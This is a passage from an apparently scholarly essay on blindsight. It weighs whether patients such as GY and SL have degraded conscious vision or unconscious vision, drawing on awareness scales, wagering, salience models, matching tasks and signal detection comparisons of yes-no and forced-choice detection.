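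### What the bottom step might still hide

A person using the PAS needs a criterion for choosing a rating above "no experience", just as someone answering a binary question needs one for saying "yes". The scale moves this problem to fainter experiences but doesn't necessarily remove it. SL, for example, was still cautious about most features and could have rated some faint impressions as "no experience".

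When the healthy participants chose the lowest step, they judged the patch correctly 51% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. Each had several hundred such trials, so any unreported experience was of very little use for the task. A patient who performed the same way would show no sign of type 1 blindsight on that task.

This check is limited by how researchers usually judge whether a scale is exhaustive, meaning that it leaves little awareness unreported. Tagliabue and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison by Sandberg and colleagues, describe the PAS as the most exhaustive of the graded scales. The usual measure is how close accuracy is to chance at the lowest step, which treats above-chance accuracy there as a fault in the scale when it might be unconscious perception. The better a scale does by this standard, the less it can show the unconscious perception that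 defenders of the unconscious-vision view are looking for. To avoid this circularity, researchers need signs of hidden awareness other than accuracy. For example, they could test whether the patient moves up a step when offered a reward for reporting faint experiences, with blank trials to catch exaggeration.

The healthy data also show that the criterion problem arises higher up the scale. The instructions defined a brief glimpse as seeing something without being able to tell its brightness, yet participants were right about the brightness on 73% of those trials. They may have had a faint impression of light or dark that didn't seem clear enough for the next rating, or the information may have guided their answers without entering experience. When they rated their experience "almost clear", they were right 86% of the time. SL's results for contrast are only somewhat lower, at 66% with a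 glimpse and 77% with an almost clear experience. In that one task she resembled a healthy person looking at a patch near the limit of visibility, as the degraded-vision view would predict.

The bottom step has another weakness that is specific to patients. Phillips notes that a person can have a clear experience that isn't visual, but even a "brief glimpse" on the PAS has to be visual. Someone who definitely felt something happen but had no sense of seeing it must choose between "no experience" and "brief glimpse", and neither is accurate. Garric tried to solve this with a scale that puts feelings and sights in a single list. Two separate questions would work better, one about how strong the experience was and one about whether it was visual.

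### Confidence ratings and bets

Some researchers prefer to ask how sure people are of their answers, because confidence questions avoid the word "see". This helps with patients who don't know what to call their experiences. But Sahraie and colleagues found that although GY's confidence and awareness ratings both rose with the speed of the stimulus, they were not equivalent. A patient can also lose confidence in an answer because a researcher has told him he is blind on that side, regardless of what he experiences.

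Bets are supposed to measure awareness without asking about it, since people who know they are right should be willing to stake money on their answers. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had GY bet on his answers in a detection task. He answered correctly on 70% of trials but bet optimally on only 48%, which they took as a sign that he was unaware of the information behind his answers. Phillips points out that the payoffs made a high bet the best choice on every trial, whatever GY knew, so a low bet might show only that he disliked losing. Bets depend on a patient's attitude to risk as well as his criterion for reporting an experience, so a cautious patient will probably look even less aware with bets than with the PAS.

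For blindsight, the PAS is more relevant than confidence ratings because the dispute is about what patients experience rather than how well they judge their own accuracy. Confidence is still worth recording as well, because a patient who repeatedly reported no experience but could tell which of their answers on those trials were correct would be hard to describe as simply guessing.

### Whether training teaches patients to say "glimpse"

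Overgaard and colleagues defend the PAS and the discussions that precede its use. They note that healthy participants found the scale accurate, and that they answered faster and more accurately when they gave clearer ratings. A sceptic may reply that a patient who has spent hours discussing faint glimpses with a researcher will start to report them.

If training only made patients more inclined to say "glimpse", they would also say it on blank trials, which SL almost never did in most of her tasks. The worry about GR remains. Blank trials do not rule out a subtler effect. A patient might sense each stimulus in some non-visual way and have learned from the training to call that sensation a glimpse. Her reports would then match the stimuli perfectly but misdescribe her experience.

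Practice can also change the ability researchers want to measure. Sahraie and colleagues found that GY had become more sensitive to moving stimuli over two years, and Derrien and colleagues list instructions and repetition among the factors that may alter both a patient's criterion and sensitivity. A trained patient may therefore see more than an untrained one. Researchers could limit these effects by teaching the scale only in the intact field, with stimuli faint enough that the patient has to use every step, and then testing the blind field without further discussion.

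The table compares what patients reported with how well they did when they denied awareness. The minimum of 92% for GY is calculated from the published totals.

| Patient | Question or scale | Awareness reported | Performance when awareness was denied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GY | "See", then "aware", in perimetry | Almost none in the blind field, then in substantial parts of it | Not tested |
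| EY | "Saw", then "aware", in perimetry | None on the blind side, then in nearly the whole field | Not tested |
| GY | Two answers, location known | 62% to 65% of trials | At least 92% correct |
| GY | Six steps | Similar to two answers | Above chance |
| GY | Two answers, blocks of 50 trials | Usually rose with accuracy | Above chance in a cluster of blocks |
| Five patients of Morland and colleagues | Informal question | None | 50% to 57%, at chance |
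| P2 | Sensation Awareness Scale | Second or third level on over half of trials with a letter | Above chance overall; unclear at the lowest level |
| P6 and P7 | Yes or no, then Sensation Awareness Scale | One "yes" between them, then ratings that separated letters from blanks | At chance overall in naming the letter |
| GR | PAS | 30 of 33 trials | 0 of 3 correct |
| SL | PAS | 65% of trials on average | At chance on the four features with enough trials |

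## Whether the vague experience could explain the correct answers

A patient may feel that something happened in the blind field without experiencing the feature they then report correctly. For example, SL often glimpsed stripes, but the glimpses did not help her judge their tilt. For experience to explain GY's much better scores, his experiences must have differed in a way that corresponded to the right answers.

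Michel and Lau doubt that vague experiences explain the patients' correct answers. Phillips suggested that part of the blind field might stand out in a "feature-agnostic" way, without seeming to have any particular colour, shape or brightness. Michel and Lau reply that such an experience cannot explain how a patient chooses between two colours or two directions. But their objection only covers experiences that neither represent the feature nor provide "relevant clues" to it. A vague feeling could be a clue if it varied with the stimulus.

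### Awareness learned from side effects

Alan Cowey, who ran many of the experiments on GY, thought that patients might become aware of a stimulus through its effects on the body. For instance, a light in the blind field may trigger a small eye movement. After many sessions, a patient could learn that this movement goes with a stimulus and report awareness whenever they noticed the movement. Michel and Lau adopt this idea because patients could then know when something had appeared without consciously knowing what it was. They think it also explains why GY responded across much more of his blind field when the instruction used the word "aware" instead of "see".

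This is a reasonable account of detection, but it could create a problem for the unconscious-vision view. If GY's eyes tended to follow a moving spot and he could feel them move, he would have a conscious clue to the spot's direction. His answer would then be based on a bodily sensation rather than on sight or unconscious guidance. Researchers could test this by recording small eye movements and checking whether they predict both the patient's answers and reports of awareness.

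### How little the tasks require

Some of the discriminations that made blindsight famous require less vision than they seem to. DB could tell an X from an O, but he probably did so by the direction or curvature of their lines. When Weiskrantz later gave him figures whose lines had the same orientations, DB fell to chance. He could not tell a square from a rectangle unless the rectangle was so long that nearly all of its outline ran in one direction. Kentridge, in *What is it like to have type-2 blindsight?*, adds that DB could not tell an upright equilateral triangle from an upside-down one, since both have sides at the same three angles. Weiskrantz concluded that DB had no remaining ability to discriminate form.

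Motion is similar. In one test that Kentridge describes, many dots drift mostly in one direction, but each soon disappears and another appears elsewhere, so nobody can follow a single dot for long. Healthy people see the overall direction easily, but blindsight patients fail entirely. In another test, a black bar grows upwards on a grey background. If the added piece is white, healthy people still see upward motion, but patients report downward motion. The patients seem to respond to the pattern of brightness changes and not to an object changing position.

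The most revealing experiments are from 2010, when Iona Alexander and Cowey tested GY and a second patient, MS. The patients had to say which quarter of the visual field contained a patch. Some patches had sharp edges, while others had blurred edges but similar brightness or contrast. According to Phillips, MS did well with sharp edges but fell to chance with blurred ones. GY got worse with blurred patches but stayed above chance.

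GY then had to say whether a blurred patch was present at all. His accuracy fell to chance with red and green patches if they appeared gradually or stayed on the screen instead of vanishing suddenly. He could still detect blue ones, but Alexander and Cowey did not test him with a blurred patch that both appeared gradually and stayed on. The experiments therefore gave no evidence that GY could use anything except sharp edges and sudden changes.

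GY's apparent colour vision also depended on sudden changes. He scored 92% when choosing between red and blue. When he closed his eyes and opened them only after the patch had appeared, he scored 48%, which is chance. The colour was still on the screen, but opening his eyes changed the whole visual field at once, so the patch no longer appeared suddenly on its own.

This result is hard to explain if GY perceived colour, consciously or unconsciously. We would expect an unconscious sense of colour to work on a patch that was already there when he opened his eyes. A defender of unconscious vision can reply that the unconscious process also needs a sudden change to set it off. Phillips describes a comparable result in another patient, CS, who lost both awareness and the ability to perform the task when the patches were blurred and appeared and disappeared gradually. Her feelings and her correct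 answers may have depended on the same changes in the stimulus, but that does not prove the feelings guided the answers.

### Choosing by the strength of a feeling

Alexander and Cowey concluded that blindsight patients detect "events" that differ in "subjective salience", or how strongly they stand out. Nicholas Humphrey had similarly proposed in 1974 that different stimuli might catch the eye to different extents.

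A well-known computer model of attention, which Phillips summarises, shows how colour could affect salience without appearing as colour. The model combines 42 maps of the visual field, of which 6 record contrasts in brightness, 12 in colour and 24 in orientation, into a single map with one salience value for each place. Someone with access only to the final map would notice that a place stood out, but would not know whether its colour, its brightness or the angle of its lines made it stand out.

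A single value, the strength of a feeling, is still enough to choose between two options. Suppose blue patches give a patient feelings that average 2.8 standard deviations stronger than those from red patches. If the patient says "blue" whenever a feeling is stronger than the midpoint between the two averages, they will be right Φ(2.8/2) = Φ(1.4), or about 92%, of the time. This matches GY's score and requires no experience of either colour. If the experimenter brightens the red patches until both colours produce equally strong feelings, the patient's score will fall to 50%.

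Alexander and Cowey found this kind of failure with blue and yellow. GY could usually tell the two apart, but not when the yellow was much brighter than the blue. A person with ordinary colour vision could still do so. Together with his remark that red and green gave him feelings of different strength, this makes a good case that he was choosing by salience, and that he felt the salience at least some of the time.

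Brogaard and Gatzia think GY inferred the colours from these feelings. They compare him to a football spectator who identifies Swedish fans by their blue and yellow face paint. If a reliable witness tells the spectator that half the Swedes and half the Danes have swapped colours, the blue and yellow fans will no longer seem Swedish, whereas a visual illusion still looks the same after someone explains it. The comparison counts against the idea that GY saw colours, but it still allows that a conscious feeling guided him, because the spectator consciously sees the paint.

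A patient who could judge only by the strength of a feeling would also have to learn from feedback which name goes with which feeling, or guess. GY said that red gave him the stronger feeling, but DB, in the 1974 experiments, said "green" when he had "a stronger feeling of something being there". A patient who guessed wrongly would score below chance, as P1 did when naming letters. If a patient without feedback were correct from the first few trials of several new colour tasks, strength could not be the whole explanation.

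### Where strength is not enough

A spot moving left should stand out about as much as one moving right, and a horizontal line about as much as a vertical one. Yet GY's judgements of direction were almost perfect in some conditions. If his experience guided those answers, it must have included more than salience.

Stoerig and Barth suggested that GY may sense only where a moving object appears and disappears. If he felt something on the left and then something on the right, he could work out that the object had moved right without experiencing the object or continuous motion. Such an experience would be vague about nearly everything except place and order, which would be enough for him to judge the direction correctly.

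GY has also described experiences of a single feature. He told an interviewer that he was sometimes aware of motion without shape, colour or depth. He also said, "sometimes I can tell you what orientation it's at", and reported that he then lost everything else. These remarks count against Michel and Lau's suggestion that experience in blindsight lacks specific content, but they don't show that he had such an experience whenever he answered correctly.

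DB's correct answers are harder to explain. He might have told some figures apart by their salience, but the horizontal and vertical lines he distinguished should have stood out equally. Phillips concedes that salience cannot easily account for everything DB did. He questions whether DB is a pure case of blindsight, partly because DB later seems to have recovered some real sight, but later recovery is weak evidence about what DB could see in 1974. Phillips has a better reply in DB's own description of the early experiments. DB spoke of a "feeling" that a line pointed one way or the other, and of the O as "smooth" and the X as "jagged". If those feelings were accurate and conscious, they were specific enough to guide his choices.

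SL's results fit the idea of salience better. Vertical and horizontal stripes should have stood out equally, which would explain why her glimpses did not reveal the orientation. Her small early success with orientation remains unexplained, but it did not recur reliably.

The objection from non-specific awareness is most persuasive for trials in which patients answer well but report no experience, such as GY's with slowly moving spots. To explain those trials, Phillips must assume that GY had a feeling with the right content and did not report it. The red and green experiments show that a vague feeling, when a patient has one, can be enough to produce correct answers. This makes his assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

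Experimenters could test how much patients rely on the strength of their feelings by randomly varying the brightness of both colours from trial to trial, so that a strong feeling no longer reliably indicated one colour. If a patient's accuracy dropped to chance, the patient had probably been relying on strength. If accuracy stayed high while the patient reported only feelings of varying strength, those feelings could not explain the answers, and Michel and Lau's objection would be hard to answer.

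### What patients say it is like

Patients describe their experiences in many ways. GY compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and to "a mouse under a blanket". He also said it resembled what a person notices when they face a window with their eyes closed and wave a hand in front of them. A bright enough flash could appear to him as a localised burst of light. In another experiment, he confidently distinguished a still pattern from an oscillating one and explained, "I imagined flicker, but I didn't actually see flicker". In *Type-2 Blindsight*, Foley and Kentridge also mention pinpricks, white halos and a feeling "as if a finger is pointing through the screen".

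Phillips notes that healthy people use similar language when their vision is poor. When a mask follows a word too quickly for them to see the word clearly, some say that it seems more like a mental image than like something on the screen. Healthy people can also experience motion without a moving object. If two discs appear one after the other with a gap of about 30 to 50 milliseconds, the discs seem to stay still, but something dark and shapeless appears to flap between them. Observers find this hard to describe but agree that they see something dark moving. The effect closely resembles GY's black shadow, and it shows that a visual experience can consist mainly of motion, with very little else.

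But these descriptions may not be literal. According to Brogaard and Gatzia, GY once said that the shadow was a metaphor, then returned to black on black as the best description he could give. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a review of the methods in this field, notes that reports of remaining experience often contradict each other. The descriptions are good evidence that GY sometimes experienced something, but they are too inconsistent to establish exactly what.

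### Matching the blind field to the intact field

Matching tasks avoid some of these problems with language. In 1999, Morland and colleagues asked GY to adjust a stimulus in his blind field until it matched one in his intact field. Kentridge reports that GY could match wavelength and speed of motion almost as accurately as a person with normal vision. He could also match the luminance (physical light intensity) of two stimuli if both were in his blind field, but not if one was in each field. Morland and colleagues concluded that whatever luminance produced in his blind field was unrelated to ordinary brightness.

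The colour matches are difficult to explain by salience alone. If GY could not compare the effects of luminance across the two fields, it is hard to see how he could have matched colours by comparing the strength of his feelings across them. He said he made the stimulus "neither too red nor too green" compared with the one in his intact field. When asked whether the colours looked like normal red or green, he replied, "Nothing is the same; I just know I can do this match".

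Morland and colleagues took a successful match as evidence that GY was conscious of the stimuli. Phillips agrees but warns that he may not have been conscious of the same features on both sides. GY's comment suggests even more caution, because he could apparently use wavelength information without finding the two experiences at all alike. This is one of the better results for Michel and Lau, and it would be even stronger if the experimenters had ruled out his noticing sudden changes as he adjusted the colour.

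Stoerig and Barth asked more directly whether anything in the intact field looked like what GY experienced in the blind field. They showed him a moving bar on the blind side and a faint moving texture on the intact side, and he accepted the two as a match. He judged the orientation and direction of the matched stimuli about equally well. The match improved when they removed the middle frames of the motion, so they suggested that he might be sensing only where the motion started and stopped.

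This is the best evidence that a vague experience could be enough to produce the correct answers. Nobody doubts that GY consciously saw the texture on the intact side and used what he saw. If his experience on the blind side was similar, it should have allowed similar scores. But the match involved moving stimuli, for which Michel and Lau accept that GY had some awareness.

Stationary stimuli gave the opposite result. Whenever the stimulus in the intact field had enough contrast for GY to see anything, he called it simply "visual" and "no match at all" for what he was aware of on the other side. Michel and Lau take this to support the idea that he knew something was present without experiencing its features. But GY was still comparing the stimulus with something he was aware of. The mismatch shows that this awareness was unlike his ordinary sight, not whether it could have helped him answer.

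### Is the experience visual?

A feeling can guide an answer whether or not it is visual, but whether it is visual matters to the two main views. If patients rely on conscious feelings that are not visual, Phillips would be right that awareness guides their answers but wrong that the awareness is vision. The unconscious-vision view would be correct only in the limited sense that patients respond to visual information without visual experience, which is much less surprising than responding to it with no experience at all.

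Kentridge argues that the experience is probably not like vision, because the processing behind it is so unlike normal visual processing. His clearest example is colour. Normally, the visual system takes account of the lighting, so a blue tile still looks blue under yellowish light. People who lose colour vision through damage to later visual areas can still see the borders between coloured regions and judge how a patch contrasts with its background. DB could not use even that contrast and matched patches by the wavelengths that reached his eyes, so he treated patches as different when they would look similar to other people. Kentridge also cannot imagine seeing the orientation and curvature of lines without seeing any object they belong to, and expects such an experience would be "visually unintelligible".

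Phillips uses much the same evidence to describe blindsight as qualitatively degraded vision. Phillips and Kentridge disagree about how much an experience can lose and still count as visual. Kentridge's difficulty in imagining the experience does not settle this, since people with normal sight may be poor at imagining what remains after such an injury.

Robert Foley, a philosopher, offers criteria for visual experience that do not depend on imagination. As Foley and Kentridge summarise them, an experience is visual if it begins with the right kind of stimulus, comes through the eyes, involves pathways that process vision, and depends on a type of processing that also occurs in normal sight. Foley thinks type 2 blindsight meets all four. These criteria are a sensible way to classify an experience we know a patient has, but they cannot show that the patient has one, because unconscious visual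 processing could also meet all four. Under these criteria, the experience would not be visual if Cowey were right and the patient was noticing their own eye movements.

Kentridge questions whether processing in the visual system makes an experience visual. He cites experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from one eye of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets still treated those signals as visual, so the brain area that processes a signal need not determine which sense the signal seems to belong to. However, these results give some support to Foley's emphasis on the eyes, because the signals seem to have stayed visual after being rerouted. Kentridge acknowledges that the surgery took place so early that the hearing area may have reorganised itself.

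The philosopher Fiona Macpherson takes a middle position, concluding that the experience is perceptual but not necessarily visual. She argues that we cannot tell whether it is visual from its supposed structure or from the underlying brain activity. It may resemble our sense of the hidden part of a partly covered object, or of an edge where nothing marks one. Foley and Kentridge point out that people with cortical colour blindness clearly see boundaries between colours without seeing the colours, so an experience of boundaries alone can be visual.

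In work before her chapter with Gatzia, Berit Brogaard treated type 2 blindsight as a visual experience and suggested that it is unusually general, much as a thought can be about red in general. Ordinary sight presents a specific shade, such as carmine. Her suggestion makes it easier to understand how a patient could see that something was there without seeing what it was. It doesn't by itself explain correct choices, since an experience of motion in general wouldn't help a patient decide between left and right.

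## Whether detection is lost or only reported too cautiously

GY often said that stationary stimuli in his blind field gave him no feeling at all. If so, a feeling can't have guided his answers about them. Phillips attributes such denials to a cautious criterion. If Phillips is right, GY should be just as sensitive to a stimulus when he says "yes" or "no" as when he picks between two intervals, because the same signal guides him in both tasks. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that this held for moving targets but apparently not for stationary ones, and researchers still disagree about why.

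### How to compare the two tasks

Forced choice is the easier task, so a fair comparison needs a correction. Each forced-choice trial gives the person two impressions, and they can judge by the difference between them. The difference averages +d′ when the spot comes first and −d′ when it comes second, so the two averages are 2d′ apart. But each impression is noisy, and the difference between two noisy impressions varies √2 times as much as either one. In standard deviations, the separation is therefore:

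forced-choice statistic = 2d′/√2 = √2 × d′

For a d′ of 1.5 this comes to 2.12. Researchers calculate the statistic by counting "first" as a hit when the spot came first and as a false alarm when it came second. They then divide the statistic by √2. If both tasks rely on the same signal, the result should equal the yes-no d′, however cautious the person is.

A strict criterion makes the yes-no d′ hard to measure. The cautious patient in the earlier worked example, who had a d′ of 1.5, would give only about one false alarm in 250 blank trials. A second false alarm, by chance, would lower the estimate to 1.3, and with none, d′ could not be calculated. The formula for d′ also assumes that impressions of spots vary no more than impressions of blanks. If impressions of spots varied twice as much, a person whose average impressions of spots and blanks were 1.5 apart would appear to have a d′ of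 1.1 with a neutral criterion and 2.1 with a strict one.

Researchers can reduce both problems by having participants answer on a scale from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". Each border between levels on the scale has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers can use the whole curve to estimate sensitivity without relying on a single border or assuming equal variation.

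### GY with moving and stationary targets

Azzopardi and Cowey made the comparison in 1997, using the same target in both tasks. In the yes-no task, GY had to say whether a target had appeared; in the forced-choice task, he had to say which of two successive intervals had contained it. Azzopardi and Cowey estimated his yes-no sensitivity from a full ROC curve, a point Michel and Lau stress. After the √2 correction, healthy people were equally sensitive in both tasks, and so was GY in his intact field. But in his blind field, he was more sensitive to stationary targets in the forced-choice task than in the yes-no task.

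The next year Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, tested GY with both static and moving targets. His criterion averaged 1.87 in the yes-no task, but it was close to zero in forced choice and in a third task, "yes or guess", in which he said "yes" if he saw the target and otherwise guessed whether it had been there.

With moving targets, GY's sensitivity was similar in the two tasks, and Azzopardi and Cowey wrote that blindsight for such targets appeared to result only from the use of different criteria in clinical and forced-choice tests. Phillips counts this as support for his view. But Michel and Lau expect GY to be aware of many moving stimuli, so on their view too he could be using a conscious signal in both tasks.

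The "yes or guess" result also supports Phillips less than it seems to. It shows that GY could relax his criterion when the instructions allowed him to. But a "yes" offered as a guess was not a claim to have experienced anything, so these answers cannot show that he had experiences he had not reported.

The two views differ over stationary targets. Derrien and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that some information was available for forced choice but not for detection, which a difference in caution cannot explain, and that this information was therefore unconscious. The first claim seems right if the measurements are sound. The conclusion that the information was unconscious needs more argument, because a person might consciously compare two faint impressions and still be bad at judging one of them alone.

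### The same gap in two monkeys

One patient is weak evidence for a general claim, but Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two macaques. Earlier work by Cowey and Petra Stoerig had suggested that monkeys without V1 treat stimuli they can locate as if nothing were there. Critics objected that the two tasks used different stimuli and were months apart, and that nobody had controlled for the animals' bias.

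Yoshida and Isa removed the left V1 from both monkeys and waited until their performance had recovered and settled. In the forced-choice task, a small spot appeared at one of two positions, and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. The yes-no task used the same spots but added trials with no spot, on which the monkey earned juice by keeping its gaze still for 700 milliseconds. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session. As a control, the monkeys also did both tasks in the intact field, with spots so dim they were hard to see.

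To predict the yes-no score, the researchers first assumed that a monkey either located the spot or guessed. A monkey that is right 90% of the time in forced choice would then locate 80% of the spots and guess correctly on half of the rest. The table shows the scores when 30% of the yes-no trials contained a spot.

| Monkey and field | Forced choice correct | Yes-no score predicted for spots | Yes-no score for spots |
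| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T, blind field | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, blind field | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, intact field, dim spots | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, intact field, dim spots | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

These percentages could still reflect caution, because a monkey that rarely finds a spot has good reason to stay still. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied the share of trials with a spot from block to block. Both monkeys looked for spots more readily when spots were common, so the blocks provided points for each monkey's ROC curve, based on 6,043 trials for one and 4,452 for the other. After the √2 correction, yes-no sensitivity in the blind field was still well below forced-choice sensitivity (p < 0.001 in each monkey). For dim spots in the intact field, the two sensitivities did not differ significantly.

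Unlike GY, the monkeys leaned towards "yes" in the blind field, clearly in monkey T and less certainly in monkey A. Yoshida and Isa suggest that GY's "yes" was a report of awareness, whereas the monkeys were trying to get juice. Whatever the reason, the gap in sensitivity does not depend on an unusually strict criterion, since it also appeared in animals without one.

It is much harder to say what the monkeys experienced. Their yes-no sensitivity was well above zero, so they detected some spots. Yoshida and Isa allow that a feeling of something happening might have guided the monkeys, but they think a complete absence of awareness is more likely because the spots did not move, and GY showed the gap only with static stimuli. That argument holds only if GY's gap was due to a lack of awareness, which is the point in dispute.

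### A criterion that won't stay still

Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed a less dramatic explanation in 2001, that a person's criterion may shift during a task. The standard calculation of sensitivity assumes that the criterion stays fixed. If it shifts, the person will accept a faint impression on one trial and reject a stronger one on the next, and the calculation will underestimate the signal behind their answers.

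Suppose the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, measured on the same scale as the impressions and independently of them. Each yes-no answer then depends on the gap between a varying impression and a varying criterion. The variances add, so this gap has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²) instead of 1, and:

apparent yes-no d′ = d′/√(1 + s²)

Forced choice isn't affected in the same way, because the person compares the two impressions. The figures below assume a true d′ of 1.5.

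| How much the criterion wanders (s) | Apparent yes-no d′ | Forced-choice statistic divided by √2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

A varying criterion could therefore produce the gap even if one conscious signal served both tasks. An ROC curve doesn't remove the problem, since every border between response levels can vary too. This variation shrinks the measured c by the same factor as d′, so GY's average criterion may have been even more cautious than the measured 1.87.

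The criterion would have to wander a lot, though. To halve the apparent d′, s must be about 1.7, which in this example is more than the distance between the average spot and the average blank. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's response on one trial affected his response on the next, as one would expect if the mechanisms that steady a criterion were out of balance. That is good evidence that his criterion moved, but the explanation would be much more secure if a model fitted to his trial-by-trial answers showed that it moved far enough to explain the gap.

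### Why the criterion might wander

Phillips starts from a theory in which two mechanisms normally set a person's criterion. One keeps it near the average of recent impressions. The other lowers it slightly after a "yes", since something present a moment ago is usually still there. Both depend on traces of earlier trials. These traces fade, so people keep the criterion steady by also drawing on older traces of similar stimuli. GY relies on his intact field in everyday life, so Phillips thinks that GY has few such traces for his blind field and that each new stimulus therefore moves his criterion a long way.

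Michel and Lau object that this should destabilise the criterion for moving targets as well. Phillips could answer that GY has more useful experience of motion in his blind field but, as Michel and Lau say, there is no evidence that GY uses information about either moving or stationary things there outside the laboratory. GY has also spent decades taking part in experiments, which should have had some effect. Phillips's account predicts that long practice with stationary targets in the blind field will steady GY's criterion and narrow the gap between the tasks.

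Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight*, attribute blindsight to a failure to relearn after the injury. The visual system's responses become much weaker, but the brain doesn't update its record of how strong they usually are, so it keeps applying a criterion suited to the old, stronger signals. In their computer simulation, a simple learning rule failed to settle on a good criterion after a sudden loss of sensitivity, though it did so after a gradual one. The simulation also reproduced GY's strict criterion, his lower sensitivity in yes-no tasks, and low confidence that poorly predicted which answers were right.

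This explanation is attractive because it accounts for so much with one fault. Phillips calls it a useful proof of concept but doubts the learning rule, and worries that some of the simulated instability comes from a workaround for cases where the criterion became infinite. GY's motion results are a harder problem. He lost sensitivity to moving and stationary targets in the same accident, so a general failure to relearn should have affected both.

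A later paper, *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023), gives partial support using a neural network trained to make visual judgements and rate its confidence in them. The researchers imitated damage to V1 by reducing activity in the first layer to a hundredth of its normal level. The network still discriminated well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. A weakened signal can therefore make confidence unreliable in a system tuned to a strong one. The simulation didn't examine the gap between yes-no and forced-choice detection, so it doesn't test the wandering criterion.

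Neither model settles whether GY had experiences. Ko and Lau chose to explain patterns of behaviour that "presumably reflect" disturbed awareness because experience itself is hard to define. *Deflating inflation* (2019) objects that they never argue for that presumption. The objection is fair, and Phillips can accept most of Ko and Lau's model while holding that the faint signals were conscious.

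Michel and Lau think GY's criterion shifted because he had no experience to base it on. Someone who sees a target can use the point where experience begins as the boundary for saying "yes", but someone responding to signals too weak to produce any experience has to invent a boundary and remember it. This account fits the difference between moving and stationary targets better than the other two, since GY often reported awareness of motion.

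Their account predicts an unstable criterion when an experimenter pushes the patient to say "yes" more readily than experience would justify. But GY's criterion of 1.87 was strict, so he does not seem to have been pushed in this way. They could reply that GY needs an even stronger signal to experience a stationary target, or that only the criteria for his more lenient answers were unstable. Estimating the instability of the strict and lenient criteria separately would help to decide, because a criterion anchored in experience should vary less.

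### Doubts about the √2 rule

All this assumes that the rule holds in people with ordinary vision, and it often doesn't. Phillips notes that a 1981 study, the first to compare the two kinds of sensitivity, found a clear mismatch, and that a 2008 review found little reason to accept the rule. Michel and Lau suspect that some of those failures came from assuming equal variation in yes-no tasks. They add that the rule held for GY's intact field and for moving targets in his blind field. If the rule were simply false, it should not have failed so selectively, although it might fail for particular stimuli.

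Peters, Ro and Lau, in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016), question why a gap between yes-no and forced-choice sensitivity should count as a sign of missing awareness. Their best suggestion is that a yes-no task requires the person to distinguish having a sensation from having none, whereas in a forced-choice task the total stimulation is the same whichever answer is correct. Someone without awareness might therefore do worse at yes-no detection. But as they recognise, this argument needs a theory connecting detection to experience, which the size of a statistical gap cannot provide.

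### Can a criterion shift be a change in experience?

Even if GY were equally sensitive in both tasks and differed from other people only in his criterion, Michel and Lau would not conclude that he had experiences he wasn't reporting. This is because his criterion might be perceptual, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before he experiences anything.

They point out that nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet people don't keep having faint experiences of elephants. Some activity must therefore be too weak to produce any experience. On this view, the level of activity needed for experience is so high in blindsight that even activity strong enough to guide correct choices doesn't reach it.

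The standard measurements cannot show whether a criterion is perceptual. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. Suppose someone calls 69% of long lines and 31% of short ones "long", which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. With fins that make every line look longer, those figures might rise to 93% and 69%, which leaves d′ at 1 but moves c to −1. Paying the person to say "long" could produce the same percentages without changing how any line looked.

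Other illusions show the same pattern. A sound played as two moving discs meet makes people more likely to see them bounce off each other than pass through, and this appears largely as a change in the criterion, c. The effect can also produce adaptation tied to a particular place on the retina, which a habit of answering would not explain. In *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* (2025), volunteers judged whether they had seen two flashes or three while hearing beeps. For flashes across the eye's blind spot, the number of beeps strongly shifted the criterion and had no significant effect on d′. The paper describes this shift as a response bias, but the same data could also fit a change in what the volunteers saw.

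Researchers have also shifted the criterion by manipulating brain activity. One team used light to control cells in V1 of mice, which made the animals more or less willing to respond but had little effect on their sensitivity. The changes came unpredictably from trial to trial, too quickly for the mice to have adopted a new strategy. Another team made monkeys more willing to report a stimulus by manipulating the superior colliculus, which lies on one of the routes that bypass V1. People give more "yes" answers and higher visibility ratings when their visual system is more excitable just before a stimulus, but they don't discriminate any better.

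Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex gives a closer parallel to blindsight. In a 2005 experiment, healthy people who received it could identify the colour or orientation of targets they said they had not seen. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, asked whether the stimulation had merely made people less willing to report faint targets. In their own experiment, it reduced people's ability to detect targets and to judge their tilt by similar amounts, so they found no selective loss of awareness. Peters and colleagues reply that the targets were so faint that performance could not have fallen much further, and that a higher criterion for reporting a target might itself be a change in what people saw.

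These findings make it unreasonable to treat every change in c as a change in what someone is willing to report, but they don't establish the kind of perceptual criterion that blindsight would require. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the person sees a line whether it looks long or short. The experiments on mice could have strengthened or weakened the visual signal without changing the animals' threshold for responding. To explain GY, Michel and Lau need a signal that is good enough for accurate choices but produces no experience, and none of the illusions involves such a signal.

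### Phillips's objections to a perceptual criterion

Phillips also objects that traditional signal detection theory has no perceptual criterion, and that the idea of one resembles an older belief in a fixed threshold below which stimuli have no effect. Experiments undermined that belief by showing that people could still use very weak signals. But Michel and Lau agree that signals below the perceptual criterion can guide choices. They deny only that such signals are conscious, and those experiments did not test whether they were.

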